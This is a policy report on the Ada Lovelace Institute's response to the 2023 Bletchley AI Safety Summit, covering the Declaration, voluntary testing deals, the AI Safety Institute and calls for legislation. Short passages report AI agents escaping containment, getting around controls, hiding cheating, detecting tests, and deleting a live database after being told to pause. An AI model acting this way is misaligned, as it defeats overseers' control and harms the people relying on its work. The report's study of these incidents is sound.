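# The Ada Lovelace Institute's response to the 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Bletchley Declaration

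## The summit, its agreements and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The UK government's effort to bring countries together on AI safety led to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, welcomed this effort and attended the summit. However, it objected that the summit dealt mainly with the most advanced AI models while systems already in use were harming people, and argued that the promises governments and companies made there needed to be backed by legislation.

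Before the summit, in *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023), the Institute welcomed the government's "commitment to driving AI safety forward at a global level". On the first day of the summit, it signed the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which opposed a narrow focus on the newest models. After the summit, the Institute's interim director, Fran Bennett, said in PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* that effective governance "must be backed by legislation".

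### The Ada Lovelace Institute

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018. It committed £5 million and asked the Institute to anticipate ethical problems and offer practical solutions "informed by public deliberation". According to the Institute's *About* page, eight organisations helped to found it, including the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Nuffield Foundation still funds it. In *Our funders*, the Institute also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation for funding, and describes itself as independent of government, universities and the private sector.

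The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", which it has pursued through opinion surveys, citizens' juries and policy reports. Its *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to the United Nations, lists past work on topics including facial recognition, Covid-19 contact tracing, vaccine passports, and algorithms in healthcare and the public sector. The Institute came to Bletchley with this background, nearly all of it in technology that was already being used on the public or was about to be.

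Two people spoke for the Institute in November 2023. One was Fran (Francine) Bennett, its interim director. She was a data scientist who had been on the Institute's board since 2019 and had run data work at Healx, a company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The Institute announced in *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) that she would cover the maternity leave of the director, Carly Kind, from May to December. Bennett stayed longer because Kind left to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Gaia Marcus took over in June 2024. Bennett went to Bletchley, according to *Francine Bennett*, the British Library's profile of her as one of its advisers.

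Michael Birtwistle was the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for law and policy. He came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, where he led the work on regulation, according to his staff page. He commented for the Institute as the summit opened, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, and again the following week, in Research Live's *UK risking being 'left behind' on AI regulation without new laws* (2023).

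### Purpose and attendance

The summit focused on "frontier AI". The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Most are foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and others can adapt to many uses. The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave as examples the large language models then underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier AI in November 2023 drops out of the category once better ones appear, even if people still use it.

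Officials also included narrow AI, which does a single task or a small set of tasks, in cases where it might have dangerous capabilities.

Within that scope, the organisers picked two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as a new model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system might not act in line with the values and intentions of the people responsible for it. The government acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale, and denied that it was playing these harms down. It said that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process were already addressing them internationally, as was the UK's own white paper on AI regulation at home.

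The summit had five objectives: to reach a shared understanding of frontier AI risks, establish a process for international collaboration, work out what individual organisations should do about safety, find areas for joint research (including on testing models), and show how safe development would let people use AI for good.

The UK Government had planned for around 100 participants, but its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put the final number at about 150. The government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 visiting governments, seven multilateral organisations, about 40 companies and industry groups, and 46 bodies under "academia and civil society", including the Ada Lovelace Institute. From China, it lists the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. The first day consisted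 of speeches and roundtables for the whole group. On the second, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of leaders and company heads, with some civil society representatives present.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the statement that the government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand, which was listed as an attendee but was not an original party, joined on 23 October 2024.

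The Declaration's first paragraphs concern AI already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, rather than frontier AI. The parties accepted that it poses significant risks "in those domains of daily life". They recognised that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, regulation, human oversight, the mitigation of bias, privacy and data protection all need attention. They added the danger of manipulated and deceptive content, called all of these issues "critically important", and affirmed that dealing with them was necessary and urgent.

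The countries next named two sources of substantial risk from frontier AI: intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They attributed both partly to the lack of a full understanding of what these models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify. In the declaration's most quoted line, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

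The countries affirmed that safety matters throughout an AI system's life, but that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of what they build. Developers should meet it through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The countries also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be transparent about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but left developers to decide how much to disclose and to whom.

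The plan of work at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk. The countries planned to identify risks of shared concern and build a common body of evidence about them. They also planned to develop "respective risk-based policies", which may differ according to national circumstances and legal frameworks. For the wider range of harms, they resolved to work through existing international forums.

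The Declaration's wording creates no legal obligations, so a developer would not break the law by ignoring it. The countries *affirm*, *recognise*, *welcome* and *note*. They *resolve* to cooperate, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue, and they use *encourage* when addressing companies. No party undertakes to pass a law, and the text includes no policy deadlines, no body to check on progress and no penalty for a country or company that does nothing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it "a statement of intent" in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

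### The testing statement

The agreement of 2 November covered a narrower subject and had fewer parties. The government issued it as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the host's record of what a meeting concluded. It lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. It also lists ten industry names, counting Google DeepMind separately from Google, which owns it: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

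China is not on the list. It did not back the proposal on testing, and its technology ministry declined to explain why. Reuters reported on the day that Chinese representatives had been left out of the second day's talks, but a later Reuters story, *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), corrected this, reporting that Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, had joined the leaders' meeting.

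The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. They agreed that developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests, and for finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Governments are responsible for the overall framework, and they recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. These external tests should cover national security, the safety of the population and significant harms to society, and should take place both before and after release.

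The governments' own commitments are mostly plans. "Depending on their circumstances", they plan to invest in public testing capability and safety research. They also plan to share results with other countries where a model will be used, if they can do so safely, and to work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards. The statement commits companies to even less. It gives developers a general responsibility for testing, but no company agrees in it to hand over a model before release, and it does not cover what should happen if a test finds something dangerous.

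The government described the companies' part more firmly elsewhere. According to the chair's summary, the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and the UK welcomed their commitments to allow testing before release. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of a "landmark agreement" and thanked the companies for deepening the UK's "privileged access" to their models. The commitments were voluntary, and Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* described the deal as legally non-binding. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was cautious about this, saying in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

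### The AI Safety Institute

On the same day, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do the government's share of the testing. AISI was a new name for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the team would become permanent, with Ian Hogarth continuing as chair. The government intended to fund it each year until the end of the decade at the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level, as long as it was still needed. Singapore and the United States, which was setting up its own institute, agreed to work with AISI. In 2025 a new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, according to the OECD's database of AI policies.

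The founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". AISI's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The case for doing this inside government was partly that the companies that made the leading models ran most evaluations of them internally, so outsiders could not verify the results, and partly that tests bearing on national security need secret knowledge.

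AISI's first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them
- loss of control, for example a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

So AISI's remit covered more than the two risks the summit chose. In the passage on society, the government named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work AISI would build on.

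According to the same paper, AISI "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe, its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests, and it would not be responsible for release decisions. It also had no power under an Act of Parliament to demand a model. The government accepted that AISI's work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". The leading companies had earlier pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, and officials would now "seek" the same for AISI, its successor. AISI's first job was to have an evaluation process ready for the models that companies expected to release in 2024.

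### Other outcomes

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead it. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France a full one about a year later. The UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also lists the Ada Lovelace Institute among the participants.

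According to the chair's summary, participants in the testing talks discussed "more ambitious policies" but put them off to later summits. Some suggested that governments test models early in training. Others proposed requiring developers, in certain circumstances, to prove a model safe before deploying it. "Multiple participants", whom the government did not name, thought the existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis.

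## The objection to the focus on frontier AI, September to 1 November 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out its case against the summit's scope nearly eight weeks before delegates arrived. On 7 September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, asked the government to adopt a broad definition of "AI safety", a term on whose meaning they saw little agreement. Michael Birtwistle wrote the article with his colleague Matt Davies. They sorted the harms of AI into four kinds:

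- Accidental harms happen when a system fails or behaves in a way nobody expected. A self-driving car crashes, for example, or software that sifts job applications discriminates against some applicants.
- Misuse harms happen when someone uses a system maliciously, such as by producing misinformation with ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
- Supply chain harms come from the way companies build AI. They include poor working conditions, environmental damage and the improper use of personal data or protected intellectual property.
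- Structural harms happen when AI changes social, political or economic systems, as when a few companies come to dominate a market or misinformation gradually weakens democratic institutions.

The summit focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control. These cover some malicious uses and some accidents, but leave out supply chains and most structural harms.

Davies and Birtwistle wanted an international safety regime to cover all four, arguing that people already use "safety" broadly when talking about medicines, air travel and food. One of their examples was whether food will stay affordable, but a definition that wide includes a good deal of economic policy, and they offered no way of deciding which harm to tackle first. In their view, the answer depends on who is asking. Deepfake pornography overwhelmingly harms women, and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain mostly affect low-income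 workers in the Global South, so a meeting without these groups could overlook harms that matter a great deal to them. The Institute was still asking who decides what "safe AI" means in August 2025, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

They also considered "frontier" a poor target for regulation because there was no agreed way to tell whether a model qualified, some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use did, and the threshold would change with every advance. Press coverage that autumn supports this. Tech Monitor defined frontier models as larger or more powerful than any then available, while City AM's *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* gave ChatGPT as an example. The September article claimed that a narrow definition would put all existing AI out of scope. The definition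 that the countries agreed at Bletchley weakens that claim because it included the best models of November 2023, though it still excluded most hiring software and benefits algorithms.

Davies and Birtwistle's main argument was that an AI system's risk depends on the setting in which people use it as well as on its capability. An organisation can cause unforeseen harm by putting a system far behind the frontier to a new use without testing it or consulting the people affected. Laboratory checks that the system runs reliably would not reveal that harm or show whether the system's decisions are fair.

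The Institute still welcomed the government's investment in understanding the newest systems, because companies disclosed little about their own research and the public needed an independent source of information. It also argued that the two sets of risks did not have to compete, since testing before release, holding developers to account and involving the public would help with both.

### October: the comparison with other industries

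The government kept the summit's focus on frontier AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Tech Monitor that frontier models posed a significant risk of harm and were developing quickly, and that it would discuss other risks with charities, academics and civil society groups around the summit. Birtwistle replied that he welcomed the international effort but was concerned that its remit had narrowed "solely" to frontier AI. He said deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination in recruitment and public services were already doing harm. Much of the wider discussion happened at the AI Fringe (2023), a separate series of events in London and around the country. The Institute was on the editorial team for the report on the events.

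The Ada Lovelace Institute made the argument at greater length in *Mission critical* (2023), a policy briefing from the last days of October. Technology policy consultant Ben Hawes and University of Southampton computer scientist Wendy Hall later quoted the briefing in *After the Summit* (2023) for the view that the summit's focus was "overly narrow". In the quoted sentence, the Institute attributed this view to "many within industry, academia and civil society" and cited only an article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. There was better evidence that many people held it. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* reported that Global Counsel, a consultancy, had found political, business and academic figures highly critical of the frontier focus, and more than 100 organisations had signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed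 opportunity".

The briefing added an argument from the government's own premise that AI would transform the economy. If so, the Ada Lovelace Institute reasoned, AI would become infrastructure, and Britain regulates infrastructure for more than worst-case risks. Regulators of medicines, transport, food and energy also ask whether a product works, whether its harms are proportionate and whether the public can trust it.

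The Institute then matched each of its four kinds of harm with measures used in another industry. To prevent accidents, drug companies must provide evidence that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Banks monitor transactions to prevent money laundering, a form of misuse. Nuclear sites limit their workers' exposure to radiation, and the energy regulator Ofgem runs renewable energy schemes to reduce the sector's greenhouse gas emissions. The Institute did not endorse these measures or judge how well they work. The comparison is good evidence that governments can regulate complicated products without understanding everything about them, but much weaker evidence that any of these measures would suit AI.

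It also compared budgets. The Frontier AI Taskforce had a one-off £100 million for 18 months, while the Civil Aviation Authority alone spent about £140 million a year and employed about 1,270 people.

The Institute ended the briefing by accepting that no single summit could "address every angle" of AI governance, but thought it just as unrealistic to treat as adequate a conversation about technical fixes for misuse and loss of control in a subset of AI systems.

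On the eve of the summit, Birtwistle told PoliticsHome that the original plan had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" and that the organisers had since added other risks, such as misinformation on a scale that might damage democratic institutions. He still thought the summit was largely about "models that don't exist yet".

As delegates were gathering, he repeated the argument about infrastructure to the Science Media Centre and drew a sharper conclusion from it: "We do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI." He argued that researchers had spent over a decade documenting the effects of AI and ways to manage them, even if nobody fully understood the newest models. Until there was legislation, he wanted governments to get detailed commitments from companies covering all AI harms, including those from systems other than frontier models.

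### The civil society communique

On 1 November the Ada Lovelace Institute published a communique signed with six other organisations and five individuals, all attending the summit. The other organisations were the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals were Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Camille Francois of Columbia University, Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the objection did not come only from people who doubted such risks.

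The signatories gave examples of AI already making or shaping decisions about people: software that manages workers and affects their pay, automated systems that decide who gets benefits, and biometric checks in migration and schools. They argued that regulating these was also the groundwork for later risks, because a country without the institutions and laws to deal with today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's. They had three priorities for any new national or international body:

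- It should examine AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and ask whether AI is the right tool for the job at all.
- It should be independent of industry. Regulators and researchers, rather than companies, should set the terms on which outside evaluators get access to data and systems.
- It should not let the need for more research delay action on known problems. The signatories thought the evidence already justified mandatory transparency and testing.

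They also admitted that they were "a limited few", since the government had invited only a small part of civil society. They wanted more people from outside the Global North to be included.

None of these statements was a reaction to the Bletchley Declaration. The communique came out on the same day and does not mention it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* quotes 17 people, none of them from the Institute. A week later, Birtwistle treated the Declaration as something to build on, telling Research Live that ministers should review their data protection bill and AI white paper in light of its commitments. The Institute took a similar line in February 2025, when it complained that the agenda of the Paris summit lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits" (UKTN, 2025).

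### Replies to the objection

The countries partly met the objection in the Declaration by recognising everyday harms, but they planned new work only on frontier AI. Academics' reactions that week differed. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that she was worried by the continued emphasis on frontier models, because systems introduced over the previous ten years were "already doing real harms". Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was pleased that the focus had moved away from existential risks "inspired" by science fiction. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who had warned beforehand that the summit might exclude civil society, told PoliticsHome that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of issues and people.

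Nicole Wheeler, who works on biosecurity at the University of Birmingham, defended the scope in comments that the Science Media Centre published alongside Birtwistle's. She argued that the summit could not cover every safety issue in two days, and that frontier risks had emerged suddenly, had received relatively little attention and needed countries to act together. She added that harms on the scale under discussion "can't be addressed after they have occurred". But she shared one of the Institute's concerns. She said that moving from "foundation" to "frontier" models made it harder to regulate systems already in use, and that governments might relax the rules on a capable model as soon as someone built a better one.

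The shortage of time explains why the organisers had to narrow the summit's focus, but not why they chose frontier AI. Hawes and Hall argued that international work on its risks "was not apparently imminent in any other forum", whereas collaboration on better-understood harms had already begun elsewhere. A European Union official told PoliticsHome that the G7's work on AI had left the EU feeling "well covered", and that perhaps there had been no need for the summit. But China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, none of which belongs to the G7, also agreed the Declaration. Hawes and Hall had the stronger argument on this point, and the Institute did not really answer it.

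They also thought it "not obvious" that the summit had held back work on present harms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs a programme on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, was more cautious, and differed from the Institute more in emphasis than in substance. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he welcomed the agreement on frontier risks but insisted that it "must not detract" from work on harms already affecting vulnerable communities. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he argued that frontier AI deserved attention because GPT-4 was so much more capable than its predecessor. If the next models improved as much, they might help criminals to mount large cyberattacks or design chemical weapons.

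Some critics suspected that large technology companies had steered the summit towards distant dangers to avoid regulation of their current products. Lewis Liu, who runs the software company Eigen Technologies, made this accusation in City AM, and Hawes and Hall thought it "reasonable to suspect" some such influence. Neither produced direct evidence. UKTN's opinion article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* replied that people should take warnings from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton at face value.

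In December 2023 it was impossible to judge whether the frontier focus had displaced other work. One later development favours the critics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the scientific report that began at Bletchley, to concentrate on risks at the frontier. The first edition had covered all four. They said they aimed to complement a new United Nations scientific panel with a wider remit. The Institute was one of their reviewers. The panel's preliminary findings deal with human rights, democracy, the economy, the environment and child safety as well as security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). So other forums did take up the wider harms, as the countries had planned, though this panel's first findings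 arrived only in July 2026.

### The evidence by late 2026

In September 2023, Davies and Birtwistle described extreme risks as "speculative", which is no longer true of cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. But nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds people back.

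Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Their evidence was published before December 2025, and several incidents followed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes an OpenAI model that got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. It also describes Anthropic models that reached outside systems because people had misconfigured the test environments. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

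These incidents show that AI agents can act against instructions outside a laboratory, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The World Internet Conference's report still rates real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, with evidence coming mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the report and Hall contributed to it, and neither is inclined to dismiss the risks of frontier AI.

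Using the strength of the evidence to decide what deserves attention also creates a problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt useless rules, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to severe harm. The Institute argued in its October 2023 briefing that uncertainty was no reason to delay regulation, since regulators in other industries manage uncertainty all the time. Applied consistently, that principle also supports early work on extreme risks.

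In the same briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute had been unsure whether 2023 was the start of a historic change or the peak of a "hype cycle", and whether existing methods would keep improving AI at the same rate. Those methods did keep improving AI, as did new techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Bengio and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Birtwistle's "models that don't exist yet" existed within a couple of years, so the decision to prepare for them looks sensible.

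Recent evidence also supports the Institute's claim about present harms. The World Internet Conference concluded that crime, false information and failures in important services had already caused considerable harm. It cites an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media, which had about 2,700 entries for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The database counts press reports sorted by software, so part of the rise may reflect more coverage. Bengio and colleagues also regard scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

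But much of this harm comes from general-purpose models, and in 2023 the Institute had put at least as much weight on older systems that make decisions about jobs and benefits. The incident totals mix disputes over automated decisions with fraud and fake content, so their growth is weak evidence about discrimination. The evidence on employment, one of the harms the Institute had called difficult or impossible to prove, is still unclear. According to the World Internet Conference, the Bank of Korea found that 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 were in work in June 2026 than four years earlier, with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring.

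The argument about context has held up best. In July 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user told it to pause changes. The platform responded by separating developers' databases from those customers rely on, which changed the setting rather than the model. Bengio and colleagues found that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world, partly because more models can now detect when someone is testing them.

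## The testing agreement and the call for legislation, November 2023

Fran Bennett gave the Ada Lovelace Institute's response to the summit's outcomes in a PoliticsHome article published between 2 November, when the companies backed the testing statement, and 5 November. She argued that without legislation, the people who develop and use AI would have too little incentive to make it safe, and regulators would lack "the scope, powers and resources they need". She saw "live opportunities" to begin in the King's Speech on 7 November, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, and in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was already before Parliament.

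Bennett did not mention the companies' testing promises in this statement, nor did Michael Birtwistle in his comments to Research Live on 8 November. The civil society communique called for enforceable rules instead of voluntary measures, but it came out the day before the testing statement, so it was not a response to the deal.

The Institute had explained its reasoning on incentives and powers more fully in its July 2023 briefing. It argued that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer unless domestic rules changed how companies behaved. It pointed out that many British regulators could only examine a technology once someone was selling or using it. Regulators might therefore fail to reach the developer of a foundation model, who is several steps further back in the supply chain, leaving the business or public body that used the model responsible for problems it could not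 fix. The Institute wanted ministers to consider giving regulators powers to demand information from developers and to set safety requirements before a product went on sale. It also wanted foundation model developers to be legally required to report to the government.

### If a model failed a test

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, thought the summit had been a success and welcomed the companies' agreement. But he told PoliticsHome that if the government discovered something dangerous about a model it would have to act, and "the mechanism for acting has not been determined".

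Suppose that in early 2024 AISI tests a new model before release and finds that it gives a novice substantial help with a cyberattack. The developer thinks its safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model anyway.

AISI would have needed the developer's consent to test the model. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, gave evidence to Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. According to the committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he accepted that the testing statement was not binding and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also told MPs that the companies had agreed in the statement to give access for testing extreme national security risks before release. The text the UK Government published contains no such promise. The separate access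 agreements that officials were negotiating with three leading developers gave AISI a firmer basis for testing, but Clifford did not say whether a court could enforce them.

The developer could also limit how closely AISI examined the model, because AISI could request deeper access to check its finding but could not require it. Clifford described a general principle that testers should get a model in whatever form the public would. AISI should be able to test the model through a chatbot if people would use it that way, test fine-tuning (training the model further on new data) if customers could do it, and have the whole model if the developer planned to publish it. Officials were not asking for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that are needed to run a copy, and Clifford did not think the tests required them. But the UK Government's founding paper for AISI listed insecure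 weights as one way for attackers to misuse a system, and a test through a chatbot would not reveal what criminals could do with a stolen copy.

AISI could report the danger to ministers and to the developer. Other governments might be shown the results but could not demand them. AISI also could not make the developer publish its own test results. Publicity might have put pressure on the company, but the AI Safety Institute (2024) said the following February that it would publish only some of its findings and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would therefore have been least free to publish details of the most alarming results, though it could perhaps have announced that a test had gone badly without explaining how.

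The testing statement set no minimum period for testing and did not require developers to wait for AISI to finish. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it was the only significant company with a chatbot of this kind. With several rivals in the market, he expected the commercial pressure to release the next version early to be "very large".

AISI was not a regulator, so the developer would make the final decision on release. Ministers could ask the company to hold the model back, and a company that valued its relationship with the government might well agree. Regulators could use their existing powers if the released model broke data protection law, for instance, but there was no new power to stop the release. In the Commons on 9 November, Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked how the government would compel a new company to join the scheme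 and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, did not name a mechanism. She replied that Britain already had "multiple regulators" and that the testing agreement was "monumental", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

### Who shared the worry

Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had already asked for more accountability in the UK Government's own press release announcing the deal. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, which had signed the communique, was one of the few civil society representatives in the room on the second day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile" until lawmakers made it part of national regulation. Like Bennett, she doubted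 that developers had an incentive to change a product if doing so conflicted with their profits. She went further than Bennett in wanting "real enforceable consequences" for harms that testers found, and no wide release until a developer had shown that it had dealt with the risks.

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, praised the UK's leadership and the recognition that governments need to monitor the development of AI as well as its deployment. But he thought the summit had not produced an agreed path towards international standards and oversight, and that it was unclear who would build one. British law alone could not have solved that problem. His colleague Carissa Véliz argued, however, that the UK should regulate AI within its own borders "as a first step" if it wanted others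 to take it seriously.

Labour also called for legislation. On the evening of 2 November it promised to make companies report to the government before training models above a certain capability level, and to require safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

### The government's case for waiting

When a journalist asked Rishi Sunak on 2 November whether the deal could reduce the risks without legislation behind it, he answered that "binding requirements will likely be necessary". But he said that passing laws takes time and the government had to move faster. He also said it needed to know exactly what it was legislating for, which it would learn from AISI's tests, and that companies were cooperating so far. Guernsey Press printed his answer at length in *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with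 tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

Donelan told MPs that a bill would take about a year, but the next set of models would come out within six months. She too accepted that "we will eventually have to legislate".

Clifford explained in his evidence why the government thought those models mattered so much. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment. Neither officials nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

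Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told the committee that another reason for not having an AI bill was that ministers had not seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was already taking action over AI. The competition regulator was studying foundation models, and Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act. Mian called the decision "really finely balanced" and said the government would keep it under review. Clifford said that, outside the most capable general-purpose models, AI usually made familiar problems bigger instead of creating new ones. A regulator that could already act on a faked photograph of a politician might need more staff and better skills to deal with thousands of them, but not necessarily a new law.

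The MPs were unconvinced. Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him. Clark thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so quickly and no regulator's powers needed adjusting. His criticism was fair, because the government was relying on an assessment it had apparently not finished.

Mian's argument was also weaker for frontier AI than for everyday uses. He told the committee that "the gap has been on the safety side" and presented AISI as the way to fill it. AISI could give the government knowledge it lacked, but not the power to act on that knowledge.

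A voluntary agreement still had considerable advantages. Officials could begin testing at once and change the arrangements as they learned more. This flexibility was useful because, as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) acknowledged, safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". If Parliament had written a pass mark into law in 2023, it might easily have chosen the wrong one. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot punish them. They had agreed, for example, not to use AISI's inputs in future versions of their models, which mattered when the testers were drawing on secret information.

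Clifford saw another advantage in focusing on a few very large companies, because small businesses could build on their models without doing the safety testing themselves. However, Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, feared that the summit agreement and a recent US executive order would protect the largest companies from new competitors by requiring government approval before release. The testing statement did not require such approval, but his warning is relevant to any law that would.

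These advantages explain why the government wanted a voluntary deal in November 2023, but they did not prevent it from preparing a bill at the same time. AISI could have started testing under the agreement while Parliament debated what should eventually replace it. A first law could have given AISI a right of access and allowed ministers to delay a release while they examined a serious finding, without defining a safe model. Parliament would have had to decide which models to cover and which findings counted as serious, but it could have done so without settling every scientific question about testing.

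### The King's Speech and the data bill

The King's Speech contained no AI bill. Clark's committee had asked in August for a "tightly-focussed" one to update existing regulators' powers. The government had suggested in its March white paper that it might legislate to make regulators take account of its AI principles. Clark called the omission "disappointing" and warned that this was probably the last chance to pass significant legislation before 2025, according to WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). The government repeated in its reply to the committee after the summit that it "will not rush to legislation", as Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported.

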